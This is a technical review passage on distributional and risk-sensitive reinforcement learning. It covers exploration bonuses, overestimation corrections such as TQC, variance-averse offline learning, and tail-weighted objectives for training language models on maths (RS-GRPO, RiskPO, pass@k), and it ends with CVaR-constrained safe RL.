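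They added the bonus to QR-DQN, removed its random actions, and trained it on 49 Atari games with three runs per game. They report an average gain of 483% in cumulative reward over ordinary QR-DQN. Almost all of this comes from one game, Venture, as Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) noted in *Pitfall of Optimism*. QR-DQN scored almost nothing on Venture, so the gain there was 22,700%. By our calculation, the average gain over the other 48 games was about 20%. Cho and colleagues also converted the results to human-normalised scores. Compared with a public implementation of QR-DQN, the bonus raised the mean from 505% to 604% but lowered the median from 121% to 110%.

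The evidence for the bonus is better in the driving simulator CARLA, where the agent reached near-optimal rewards about twice as fast as QR-DQN. QR-DQN did no better than DQN, so predicting the distribution evidently helped on this task only when the agent also used it to explore. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the same bonus works better with a more accurate estimate of the variance.

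A weakness of this method is that the multiplier depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent has tried a particular action. After a million steps, an action the agent has never tried gets the same small multiplier as one it has tried thousands of times.

### Measuring noise and ignorance separately

Information-directed exploration avoids this by estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The agent can measure its ignorance by training several critics and seeing how much their averages disagree, and it can use a distributional critic to measure the noise. It then picks the action with the lowest ratio of

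(estimated loss from taking the action)² / information gained

A common measure of the information gained from trying an action is log(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ is the agent's uncertainty about the action's average return and ρ is the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose σ is 1 for two slot machines whose payouts have standard deviations of 1 and 9. The information gained from one play is 0.69 for the steadier machine and 0.012 for the noisier one, a ratio of about 56. Under this measure, a larger predicted spread makes an action less attractive to explore, which is the opposite of a spread bonus's effect.

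### Randomising the attitude to risk

Cho and colleagues argue that any fixed preference for spread biases exploration, even if it fades. Their method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), changes the preference at every step by drawing random weights for the quantiles. It chooses the action with the highest weighted average, but builds the target from the ordinary, unweighted distribution. The weights move towards equality during training. They prove that if this happens fast enough, the predicted averages converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy.

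Machine A's four quantiles are all 10, and machine B's are 0, 0, 18 and 18. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, B scores 13.5 and the agent plays B. If the weights are reversed, B scores 4.5 and the agent plays A. A third machine that always pays 5 would score below A whatever the weights, so the agent would not play it, while an agent that explores at random sometimes would.

The test used a chain of five states, with the agent starting in the middle. The left end gives a reward of about 10, and the right end gives one of two rewards that average 9. The table shows how often each agent took the best action in runs of 20,000 steps, as the gap between the two right-end rewards grows.

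| Exploration method | Right end pays 8 or 10 | 5 or 13 | 1 or 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions (QR-DQN) | 12,293 | 12,108 | 11,619 |
| Fading upper-tail bonus | 9,997 | 9,251 | 7,257 |
| Same bonus, times a random number | 14,344 | 15,507 | 13,404 |
| PQR | 14,546 | 15,142 | 14,354 |

The agent with the fading bonus did worse than one acting at random, and its performance dropped as the noise increased. By the time it began trying the left end, the bonus had become too small to encourage much exploration. Multiplying the bonus by a random number, which could be negative, fixed most of the problem. This is good evidence that the constant optimism caused the failure, though it comes from a very small environment.

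The Atari results are less clear. Over 55 games and 50 million frames, PQR had a mean score of 1,121% against 559% for QR-DQN, but its median was only slightly higher, at 124% against 118%. By our calculation from the raw scores, two games, Video Pinball and Berzerk, account for the whole gain in the mean. With sticky actions, which add randomness to the games, the difference in medians was larger, at 123% against 93%. Cho and colleagues took the QR-DQN scores from public benchmarks, so differences in implementation may also have contributed to the gaps.

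Pessimism might also help exploration. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports better exploration from policy objectives that emphasise poor outcomes.

### Does a categorical loss cause exploration by itself?

These methods change how the agent chooses actions, so they can't explain why C51 beat DQN while acting only on averages. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that could. They use the same split of the target as the optimisation theorem described earlier, into a spike at the average and a remainder μ. If q is the critic's prediction, the loss becomes

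−log q(average) + αH(μ, q)

where H is the cross-entropy and α depends on how much probability is in the remainder. They compare the second term to the bonus that SAC gives its policy for varied actions, and argue that it leads the agent to explore in a way that responds to uncertainty. They report that this term was crucial to the advantage of distributional agents on Atari and simulated robots.

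The argument linking the loss to exploration is weak because it relies on a new algorithm, which adds an increasing function of the cross-entropy H(μ, q) to the value of the next state. An agent trained this way would seek out situations where the cross-entropy is high. C51 instead reduces the cross-entropy by changing its predictions, and it gets no reward for visiting those situations. The new bonus could also have the slot-machine problem, because the cross-entropy stays high for a noisy return even when the critic predicts it perfectly.

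HL-Gauss is further evidence against this explanation. It scored higher than C51 on Atari, even though the width of its targets carries no information about uncertainty.

A distributional critic could still change exploration even if the agent never uses the predicted spread. In the Phoenix experiment described earlier, updates changed the agent's preferred action far more often with IQN than without it. Such frequent changes would lead the agent to try more actions.

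### The offline test

Offline learning can test all of these exploration explanations. An offline agent collects no data of its own, so better exploration can't help it. If distributional agents do better only because they explore better, their advantage should disappear offline.

In the offline Atari experiments by Farebrother and colleagues, where agents learn from fixed data and don't explore, C51 and HL-Gauss both still beat squared error. Exploration therefore can't explain the whole gain, although it might add to it when agents collect their own data. Comparing the gain online and offline, with the same games and critics, would give a rough estimate of how much exploration adds.

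Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, provide newer offline evidence from simulated robots navigating mazes. In one humanoid maze, their agent did better with a categorical critic than with a scalar one, but the categorical version also penalised variance, which a scalar critic can't do. In another humanoid maze, their agent still succeeded in 77% of attempts with this penalty switched off, compared with 25% and 45% for two scalar agents with the same general type of policy and multi-step targets. This fits the Atari result, but the agents differed in other ways too.

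### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning builds its target from the highest predicted value at the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is 12 three times in four and 8 otherwise, which averages 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 too high. In general, if U(a) is an error that averages zero for every action,

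E[maxₐ (Q(s,a) + U(a))] ≥ maxₐ Q(s,a)

Bootstrapping makes this worse by passing the error back to earlier states. If every state adds an error of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total overestimate grows towards 99. Continuous control has the same problem because the policy network learns to choose actions the critic overrates.

The usual correction for overestimation in continuous control is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that this allows only coarse control, because adding a third critic makes the estimate much more cautious and there is no setting in between. They also object that the agent ignores every prediction except the lowest.

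Reduced overestimation is unlikely to explain the original gains of C51 and QR-DQN. Both use the action with the highest predicted average in their targets, as DQN does, so they have no built-in protection against overestimation. Rainbow includes double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, but removing Rainbow's distributional critic still lowered its score.

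### Dropping the highest quantiles

Kuznetsov and colleagues' method, Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), trains several quantile critics and discards their highest predictions. Suppose two critics predict these returns for the next action:

- critic 1: 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 (average 5)
- critic 2: 3, 5, 6, 9, 17 (average 8)

The usual correction would use 5 and discard critic 2's estimate. TQC instead pools the ten numbers, which average 6.5, and drops some of the highest. Dropping one gives an average of 5.33, dropping two gives 4.88 and dropping three gives 4.43. The researcher can therefore adjust the correction in small steps.

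The full method usually has five critics with 25 quantiles each. It sorts all 125 predictions, typically drops the top ten, and uses the other 115 to build the target for every critic. The policy network learns from the average of all the predictions, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and a second cut would make the estimates too low.

Truncation lowers the value of a variable return more than that of a steady one, even when the critic's estimates are correct. At the commuter's third station, the five quantiles are −20, −5, −5, −5 and −5, with an average of −8. Dropping the highest quantile lowers the average to −8.75, although −8 was correct. TQC treats randomness in the world as a sign that an estimate may be too high. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how this randomness is related to overestimation.

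The method worked well on five simulated robots. The table gives average returns in thousands over ten seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | SAC | TQC | Quantiles dropped per critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.86 ± 0.58 | 3.71 ± 0.16 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.41 ± 5.14 | 18.09 ± 0.34 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5.76 ± 0.46 | 7.03 ± 0.62 | 2 |
| Ant | 6.16 ± 0.93 | 8.01 ± 0.87 | 2 |
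| Humanoid | 7.76 ± 0.46 | 9.54 ± 1.18 | 2 |

TQC's largest gain over SAC, 46% on HalfCheetah, came with no quantiles dropped, so truncation can't have caused it. TQC also used more and larger critic networks, and it didn't take the lower of two predictions as SAC does. Taking the lower one may have made SAC's estimates too low on this task.

Kuznetsov and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by turning SAC into TQC one step at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four seeds. Larger critics helped slightly on Walker2d but not on Humanoid. Switching to quantile critics, while still using the critic with the lower average, improved results on both tasks, especially Humanoid. Truncation then made the results on Walker2d more stable and seemed to reduce the differences between seeds on Humanoid. Increasing the number of critics from two to five improved results on both tasks again.

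Quantile critics therefore helped before truncation was added. But in Ding and colleagues' results, the quantile critic IQN did slightly worse than SAC's scalar critic on both of these tasks. The two studies used different quantile critics and code, and neither used many seeds, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also varied the number of dropped quantiles. Dropping two or three per critic worked best on these tasks, and dropping none was much worse. But an agent that drops none has no correction except averaging over its critics, so this comparison shows that some correction is needed, not that truncation is the best one. Changing the number of critics in SAC's usual correction did not improve on SAC's published results, which is better evidence for truncation.

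### Penalising variance in recorded data

Overestimation is especially harmful in offline learning because the agent can't try an overrated action and discover its mistake. The training data often mix recordings of good and bad policies, so the same action may lead to success in one recording and failure in another. Multi-step targets make the returns vary even more.

Kang and Kwon's agent generates several candidate actions and uses a categorical critic to choose among them. It ranks them by a weighted average in which a return zᵢ with probability pᵢ has a weight proportional to

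pᵢ(1 − C(zᵢ))^δ

Here C(zᵢ) is the probability of a return of zᵢ or less, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and a higher δ gives more weight to the worse returns. With many narrow bins, the result is close to the average worst return from δ + 1 independent tries. For the commuter with δ = 2, that is the average worst of three train journeys. The chance of three journeys without a breakdown is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the train's value is 0.512 × (−15) + 0.488 × (−30) = −22.3. The 18-minute walk stays at −18, so the commuter would walk.

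Kang and Kwon compared this rule with others in the same agent. The table gives the success rates in two mazes, with the spread across five seeds.

| Rule for ranking actions | Maze with random teleporters | Maze with noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 38% ± 7 | 84% ± 2 |
| CVaR | 54% ± 16 | 2% ± 1 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 46% ± 8 | 85% ± 4 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71% ± 7 | 93% ± 3 |

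Success rate is itself an average, yet a rule that penalises variance can achieve a higher success rate than one that maximises only the predicted average. The 33-point gain in the teleporter maze is large compared with the differences between seeds. CVaR's 16-point gain is much less certain, and CVaR failed almost completely in the other maze. A likely reason is that when most recordings end in failure, every action has the same bad worst case, so CVaR scores good and bad actions alike.

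Their own rule can fail in the same way. They set δ to 7 in the teleporter maze and 2 in the noisy one, where success fell to zero once δ reached 5. The table also covers only one goal per maze. Over five goals in the teleporter maze, their agent averaged 57% success, against 42% for the best competing agent. On one of those goals, though, it reached only 22%, while a competing agent with a scalar critic reached 44%.

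Kang and Kwon attribute the gains to lower variance, but CVaR raised success in the teleporter maze while slightly increasing the variance of the predicted returns. They also warn that the penalty may make an agent too cautious when the environment is random. Yet their largest gain over the plain average came in the maze with random teleporters, perhaps because avoiding the teleporters is a good policy there. On six walking and running tasks with frequent rewards, where the recordings contained fewer rare successes to misjudge, their agent averaged 80.0, barely above the 79.4 of the best competing method.

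## Training on the tails to raise the average

Researchers can also change the objective itself, rather than the critic's predictions, so that the agent trains mainly on its best or worst results. Some of these methods have reportedly achieved higher average returns than training on the average. Such gains are possible only where ordinary training fails to find the policy with the highest average return. Training on the tails may lead the agent to a better policy, but the policy that is best under the new objective can have a lower average return than the one that is best on average.

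### Two tail-aware objectives

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of returns, can be written in terms of the return's quantiles F⁻¹(u):

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

For the commuter's train, the worst fifth of journeys all return −30, so CVaR is −30 at α = 0.2. At α = 0.4, half of the journeys counted are ordinary good days, so CVaR rises to −22.5. At α = 1, it equals the average of all journeys, −18.

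The entropic objective uses every return but weights them unequally:

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

Here r is the return and β sets the attitude to risk. Marthe and colleagues showed that classical methods can optimise this exponential utility exactly. It approaches the average return as β approaches 0, the best possible return as β grows, and the worst as β becomes very negative. With β = 0.1, the train is worth −16.7, so the commuter prefers it to an 18-minute walk. With β = −0.1, the train is worth −20.3, so the commuter walks.

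### What changes when answers are right or wrong

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability p and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then exp(βr) is e^β with probability p and 1 otherwise, so the entropic objective becomes

J(p) = (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1))

This rises with p whatever the value of β. For any single question, the best policy is still to answer correctly every time, and a policy with a higher chance of success always has a higher score. The objective matters only because a model trains on many questions at once. Its slope is

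w(p) = (e^β − 1) / (β(1 + p(e^β − 1)))

and the gradient for each question is w(p) times the ordinary gradient of p. At β = 4, the weight is about 2.1 for a question the model gets right 10% of the time, and 0.27 for one it gets right 90% of the time. One more percentage point on the hard question therefore counts almost eight times as much as one on the easy question.

*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same formula holds exactly for a finite group of sampled answers, where p is the share that were right. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model still learns nothing from the question, because the gradient is zero and a larger weight doesn't change that.

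CVaR is much less useful for a single right-or-wrong question, because it stays at 0 until the probability of a correct answer, p, exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the objective does not change when a model improves from 10% to 70% accuracy on the question. A method that trains on the worst results therefore has to pool several questions.

### Seeking risk within a question

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, applied the entropic objective to GRPO's groups of answers. Their version, RS-GRPO, replaces each answer's advantage with

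(1/β) [exp(βr) / (group average of exp(βr)) − 1]

The first test of the objective used 100 slot machines with fixed payouts. The best machine paid 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on one that paid 0.6. Policies with β below 4 settled on 0.6, while those with β of 4 or more reached 1.0.

A smaller example shows how ordinary training gets stuck. Three machines pay 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and a softmax policy plays them with probabilities of 2%, 80% and 18%. The machine paying 0.6 pays more than the average of 0.5, and its score rises fastest because the policy plays it so often. After one expected gradient step of size 1, the probability of playing the best machine falls from 2% to 1.92%. With β = 4 it rises to 2.03%, because the objective exaggerates the difference between 1.0 and 0.6. Jiang and colleagues proved that a large enough β always raises the best action's probability, but that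 increasing β beyond some point makes each step smaller.

RS-GRPO can't help language models in this way when rewards are 0 or 1, because there is no answer with a reward of 0.6 to get stuck on. The objective then only changes how much weight each question gets. The slot machine results therefore support the entropic objective with graded rewards, and the maths results need a separate explanation.

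The table gives average scores over six maths tests, for a single answer (pass@1) and for at least one right answer in 32 (pass@32).

| Model and training questions | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 24.5% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
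| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-12k | 23.7% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-12k | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Pass@32 rose in every row, by 1.6 to 5 points. Pass@1 rose by 1 to 3 points in four rows and was flat in the other. The average gives six tests equal weight, although five have only 30 or 40 problems and the sixth has 500. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to every problem in the small tests, so luck in the sampling matters little, but the table has no error bars for differences between training runs.

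They also compared GRPO and RS-GRPO problem by problem for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath. About 8% of problems were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were always solved under GRPO but only usually solved under RS-GRPO, while 1% showed the reverse. Shifting weight from easy problems to hard ones would produce this pattern.

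### Training on pass@k

A more direct way to reward occasional success is to train on pass@k. For a question the model answers correctly with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its slope with respect to p, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, is the weight the question gets in training. With k = 4, the weight is 2.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.004 at p = 0.9, so the model almost stops learning from a question once it usually answers correctly.

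According to *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this reward makes a model explore more varied answers, which then improves its single answers (pass@1) too. But when Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three combinations of model and training data, its average pass@1 was 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than GRPO's, although its pass@32 was 3.7 to 5.8 points higher. They attribute RS-GRPO's better pass@1 to the weight it keeps on questions the model already answers well.

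### Averting risk across questions

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) grouped questions into bundles of five and scored each bundle by its number of right answers. Their training objective gives extra weight to the worst fifth of bundles and ignores the best fifth.

Let a and b be the scores at the 20th and 80th percentiles. A bundle that scores b or more has an advantage of 0. Below b, the advantage falls by 1 for each missing right answer, and below a it falls by 1 + ω, where ω sets the extra weight. If a is 2, b is 4 and ω is 1, bundles with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 right answers have advantages of 0, 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6. One more right answer therefore raises the advantage most in bundles that score below a.

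Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on six hard maths benchmarks. RiskPO's average pass@1 was 46.65%, compared with 43.87% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, and 40.41% for GRPO itself. Much of this lead comes from a few problems in the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. RiskPO solved ten in each, while DAPO solved nine in one and eight in the other. By our calculation, those three extra problems account for 60% of RiskPO's lead over DAPO, and eight extra AIME problems account for about 70% of its lead over GRPO.

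The gains were smaller on MATH and GSM8K, two easier benchmarks with many more problems. RiskPO averaged 68.25%, DAPO 67.75% and GRPO 66.55%. Without bundling, RiskPO scored 65.80%, below GRPO, which fits the problem with CVaR on single right-or-wrong questions. With bundles of ten, it scored 66.65%, roughly the same as GRPO. None of the six alternatives to the 20th and 80th percentiles beat DAPO, so RiskPO's advantage on these tests depends on settings that the researchers compared on the same tests.

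A version that gave extra weight to the best bundles led RiskPO for the first 50 training steps, then stalled at about 54% on MATH while RiskPO reached 56%. Both versions used bundles, so the direction of the weighting made a difference. But the ablations don't include a bundled version that trains on the plain average, which would be the best way to measure how much the focus on the tail helps.

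### Why the two approaches agree

RS-GRPO uses a risk-seeking objective and RiskPO uses a risk-averse one, yet both papers report better results than GRPO. These findings are consistent once we separate variation within a question from variation between questions.

RS-GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes among the answers to one question. With right-or-wrong rewards, this shifts weight towards questions the model rarely solves, so the objective penalises uneven success across questions. Suppose one model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while a second model solves both 45% of the time. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 45%, but the second scores higher on the entropic objective at β = 4, averaging 0.81 against 0.72.

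RiskPO emphasises its worst bundles, which tend to contain hard questions, so it shifts learning towards hard questions, as RS-GRPO does. Its risk-seeking ablation shifted learning towards the best bundles, which tend to contain easy questions. Since RS-GRPO does the opposite, the ablation's failure isn't evidence against it.

Hard questions may not explain all of RiskPO's gain. Its advantages are never positive, so it mostly makes poor answers less likely and never directly reinforces good ones. This could keep the model's answers varied. Jiang and colleagues found that with a rival pass@k method, whose advantages were always positive, answers quickly lost their variety and accuracy suffered. RiskPO did keep its answers more varied than GRPO's, and Ren and colleagues give a theoretical argument that attention to the lower tail is the reason. No one seems to have tested the effect of focusing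 on the lower tail separately from the effect of never using positive advantages.

### Would plain difficulty weighting do as well?

With right-or-wrong rewards, RS-GRPO weights questions by difficulty, so giving each question the weight w(p) directly would produce the same updates. The practical question is which weights to use. The table compares several objectives, omitting constant factors for GRPO.

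| Objective | Weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with its usual scaling | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Log of the success chance | 1/p | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Pass@4 | 4(1 − p)³ | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Entropic, β = 4 | w(p) | 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that this gives extra weight to the easiest questions as well as the hardest. Jiang and colleagues omitted this division in both of their methods, so their experiments compare the entropic weights with equal weights.

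Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to average accuracy. All of them rise with p, so a model flexible enough to solve every question would reach the same optimum with any of them. Davis and Recht compare the choice to picking between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. Under their argument, the weights can still affect how learning proceeds, and any gain in pass@1 would have to come from that effect.

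Several methods choose the weights directly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on the log of the success chance p, while *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) uses a temperature setting to move the weights between 1 and 1/p. *CurveRL* (2026) bases the weights on the spread of success rates across the training questions, and argues for stronger risk-seeking when the questions are hard for the model. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that researchers haven't settled which weights suit which situation.

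Yu and colleagues ran some of the most useful controls, using diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in several words at a time. They lowered β as the model filled in more of the text. With a 4-billion-parameter model, pass@1 was about 1.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.9 points higher on AIME 2025 than with equally weighted GRPO. A constant β of 1.5 came within 0.4 and 0.5 points of the varying version, so most of the gain came from weighting the questions. Rescaling the advantages to the same overall size as GRPO's changed pass@1 by at most 0.24 points, so larger updates don't explain the gain. The evidence is still limited because they chose their settings and the best stage of training using the test results, and their error bars don't cover repeated training runs.

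### How hard questions can lower average accuracy

Extra weight on hard questions can also reduce average accuracy. For each question, training on pass@k pushes the model in the same direction as training on pass@1, yet pass@1 sometimes falls. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to all questions sharing the same network, so that an update that helps one question can hurt another.

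Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A small change to the model would raise accuracy by 2 points on the easy half and lower it by 1 point on the hard half, so average accuracy would rise by half a point. Pass@4 weights the easy half by 0.004 and the hard half by 2.9, so the change scores 0.004 × 2 − 2.9 × 1, which is negative. Training therefore makes the opposite change, and average accuracy falls by half a point. RS-GRPO could fail in the same way, because its entropic weights at β = 4 also give a negative score, 0.27 × 2 − 2.1 × 1.

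Barakat and colleagues proved that the two objectives conflict exactly when

E[w(x)a(x)] < 0

Here w(x) is the weight on question x, and a(x) measures how much an update that helps x also helps the average. If hard questions mostly teach skills that transfer to other questions, giving them extra weight doesn't conflict with raising the average. This may be why RS-GRPO raised pass@1 for some models and left it flat for another, although Jiang and colleagues didn't measure interference.

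### When the best policy itself changes

When rewards are right-or-wrong, the best policy for each question is the same under a tail-aware objective as under the average. In other tasks, a tail-aware objective can favour a different policy, and training that succeeds at that objective then lowers the average.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses several such tasks. In one maze, the agent can reach the goal in 6 steps by passing a guard or in 14 by going around. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. Passing the guard also adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The short route returns 4 on average and the long route −4. But by our calculation, the worst fifth of trips past the guard average about −38, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 should take the long route.

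The loss is larger in a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. The table gives the results we calculated for three simple policies, ignoring discounting.

| Stake on each bet | Average gain | Average gain in the worst fifth of games |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +252 | −16 |
| A quarter of the tokens | +21 | +1.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

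An agent that stakes everything loses all 16 tokens in 74% of games and finishes with 1,024 in the rest. An agent that maximises CVaR has to give up most of the average gain.

The best policy for such objectives may also depend on what has already happened. A gambler who is well ahead can take a loss that would push another gambler into the worst fifth of outcomes. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) therefore add a running total of past rewards, called stock, to the state. This lets methods that learn the return distribution optimise CVaR and many other objectives, including a risk-seeking version of CVaR. They built an agent on QR-DQN and tested it in small gridworlds and on Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores on request. When the requested score is below the maximum,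 the designer wants a lower average.

### When training ignores the successes

CVaR training can also do badly at maximising CVaR itself. The usual method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and discards the rest. At α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the data, including every episode in which the agent did unusually well. Researchers call this blindness to success. If the episodes it keeps all have the same return, the gradient vanishes.

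In the betting game, this method learned to stake almost nothing. Staking a quarter of the tokens would have been better both on average and in the worst fifth of games, so the problem was the training method rather than the objective.

Mead and colleagues propose keeping every episode but capping its return at C, so that the agent maximises E[min(R, C)], where R is the return. Suppose C is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α under the policy with the best CVaR. For any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α × CVaR to the capped average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. Hence

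E[min(R, C)] ≤ α × CVaR + (1 − α)C

The policy with the best CVaR reaches this limit because the returns of its worst episodes are all at or below the cap and the rest are at or above it. Maximising the capped average thus also maximises CVaR. The right cap is unknown at first, so the method gradually moves it towards the boundary between the current policy's worst episodes and the rest, never letting it fall below a chosen minimum.

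In a harder version of the maze, all six runs with capping found the safe route. When PPO trained only on the worst 5% of episodes, two of six runs found it, one went past the guard and three never reached the goal. The older CVaR method never reached the goal. Capping's performance depends on the minimum cap, with a low minimum working best in the mazes and a higher one in the betting game. Even with capping, the objective itself lowers the average return, because a successful agent still takes the longer route.

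### Expectiles and mixed objectives

Other objectives emphasise bad outcomes without discarding the good ones. One is the expectile, the number k that minimises a weighted squared error. For costs, where lower is better, the weight is ν when the cost is above k and 1 − ν when it is below. At ν = 0.5 the expectile is the average. For the commuter's journey time, the average is 18 minutes and the expectile at ν = 0.9 is 25.4 minutes.

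*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) compared this objective with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method for maximising the average. The table shows average returns on three simulated robots.

| Objective | Reacher | Hopper | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (REINFORCE) | −28.5 | 340 | 998 |
| CVaR, level 0.9 | −28.1 | 350 | 965 |
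| Average with a variance penalty | −20.8 | 431 | 998 |
| Expectile, ν = 0.65 | −18.3 | 1,000 | 947 |
| Expectile, ν = 0.9 | −20.5 | 1,055 | 1,000 |

On Hopper, the expectile objective tripled the average return. Patel and colleagues suggest that the unequal weights may have helped, but say they have no theoretical justification for this. They note that REINFORCE never found a reasonable policy for Hopper. The scalar SAC agent in Ding and colleagues' experiments returned about 3,600 on a Hopper task, so all these methods were probably far from the best average. The comparison used only ν = 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9. A run at ν = 0.5 would have helped separate the effect of the unequal weights from other differences between the algorithms.

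Mean-CVaR is a simpler compromise, a weighted sum of the average and CVaR with weights ω and 1 − ω. With ω = 0.5 and α = 0.2, each journey in the worst fifth counts six times as much as each of the rest, and the commuter's train scores −24. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) includes mean-CVaR in a family of objectives that can keep some weight on successful episodes.

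Moghimi and Ku also show that a tail-aware agent can lose average return needlessly if it is cautious at every step. An agent that plans for the worst fifth of outcomes at each of three independent steps is planning for a combination that occurs in only 0.8% of episodes. In a simulated trading task, they compared an agent that applied CVaR to the whole episode with one that applied it at each step. The two did about equally well in the worst fifth of episodes, but the whole-episode agent had the higher average return. Because the agents also differed in other ways, Moghimi and Ku repeated the comparison with a different risk measure and the same underlying algorithm for both agents. Applying caution at each step again lowered the average return.

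## Whether safety constraints cost capability

Constrained training still maximises the average return, but adds a limit on some cost or on the worst outcomes. Whether the limit reduces capability depends on what we measure. It could lower the best average that any policy can achieve, lower the average that training reaches in practice, or weaken abilities unrelated to the limit. Some agents trained with a limit have earned higher averages than agents without one, which suggests that a limit does not always lower the average reached in practice.

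### The best achievable average can't rise

Let J(π) be the average return of policy π. Let π* be the best of all policies and π_C the best of those that respect the limit. Since π_C is itself one of all the policies, and none of them beats π*,

J(π_C) ≤ J(π*)

A safety limit doesn't reduce the best achievable average return if at least one policy with the highest average respects the limit. If every such policy breaks it, the best achievable average falls.

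Suppose the commuter has to choose one way of travelling and keep to it, and her worst fifth of journeys must average no more than 25 minutes. The train averages 18 minutes overall, but its worst fifth of journeys average 30 minutes. If the walk takes 17 minutes, she would walk even without the limit, so the limit doesn't lengthen her average journey. If the walk takes 19 minutes, the limit rules out the train and makes her average journey a minute longer.

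Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that the loss from a CVaR limit can't be arbitrarily large. If no return exceeds M and the limit applies to the worst fraction α of returns, then

J(π_C) ≥ [J(π*) − (1 − α)M] / α

For the commuter with the 19-minute walk, J(π*) is −18, M is −15 and α is 0.2, so the bound is −30. Her actual average under the limit is −19, so the guarantee is very loose.

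### How a limit can help an imperfect learner

Training rarely finds the best policy, and a safety constraint can rule out some bad ones. Of the two slot machines from earlier, A always pays 10, while B pays 0 or 18 with equal chance, an average of 9. Suppose an agent plays each machine four times and then commits to the one with the higher observed average. It will choose B if B pays 18 on at least three of the four plays, which has a probability of 5/16. The agent's expected payout per play after committing is therefore about 9.69.

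The agent may now choose a machine only if the worst fifth of its observed payouts averages at least 5. A single 0 in four plays rules B out, so the agent chooses B only if all four plays paid 18, which happens one time in 16. The agent's expected payout rises to 9.94, still below 10, the most it could earn with or without the constraint.

The limit helped because the risky machine, B, was also the worse one. If B instead paid 0 or 22, its average would be 11 and the agent should choose it, but the limit would lower the expected payout from 10.69 to 10.06. So the same rule can raise or lower the average a learner reaches, depending on whether the risky options are better or worse than they look.

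### Putting a price on risk

The usual way to train under a limit is to charge the agent for its costs and adjust the price. If C(π) is the average cost per episode and b is the limit, the agent maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

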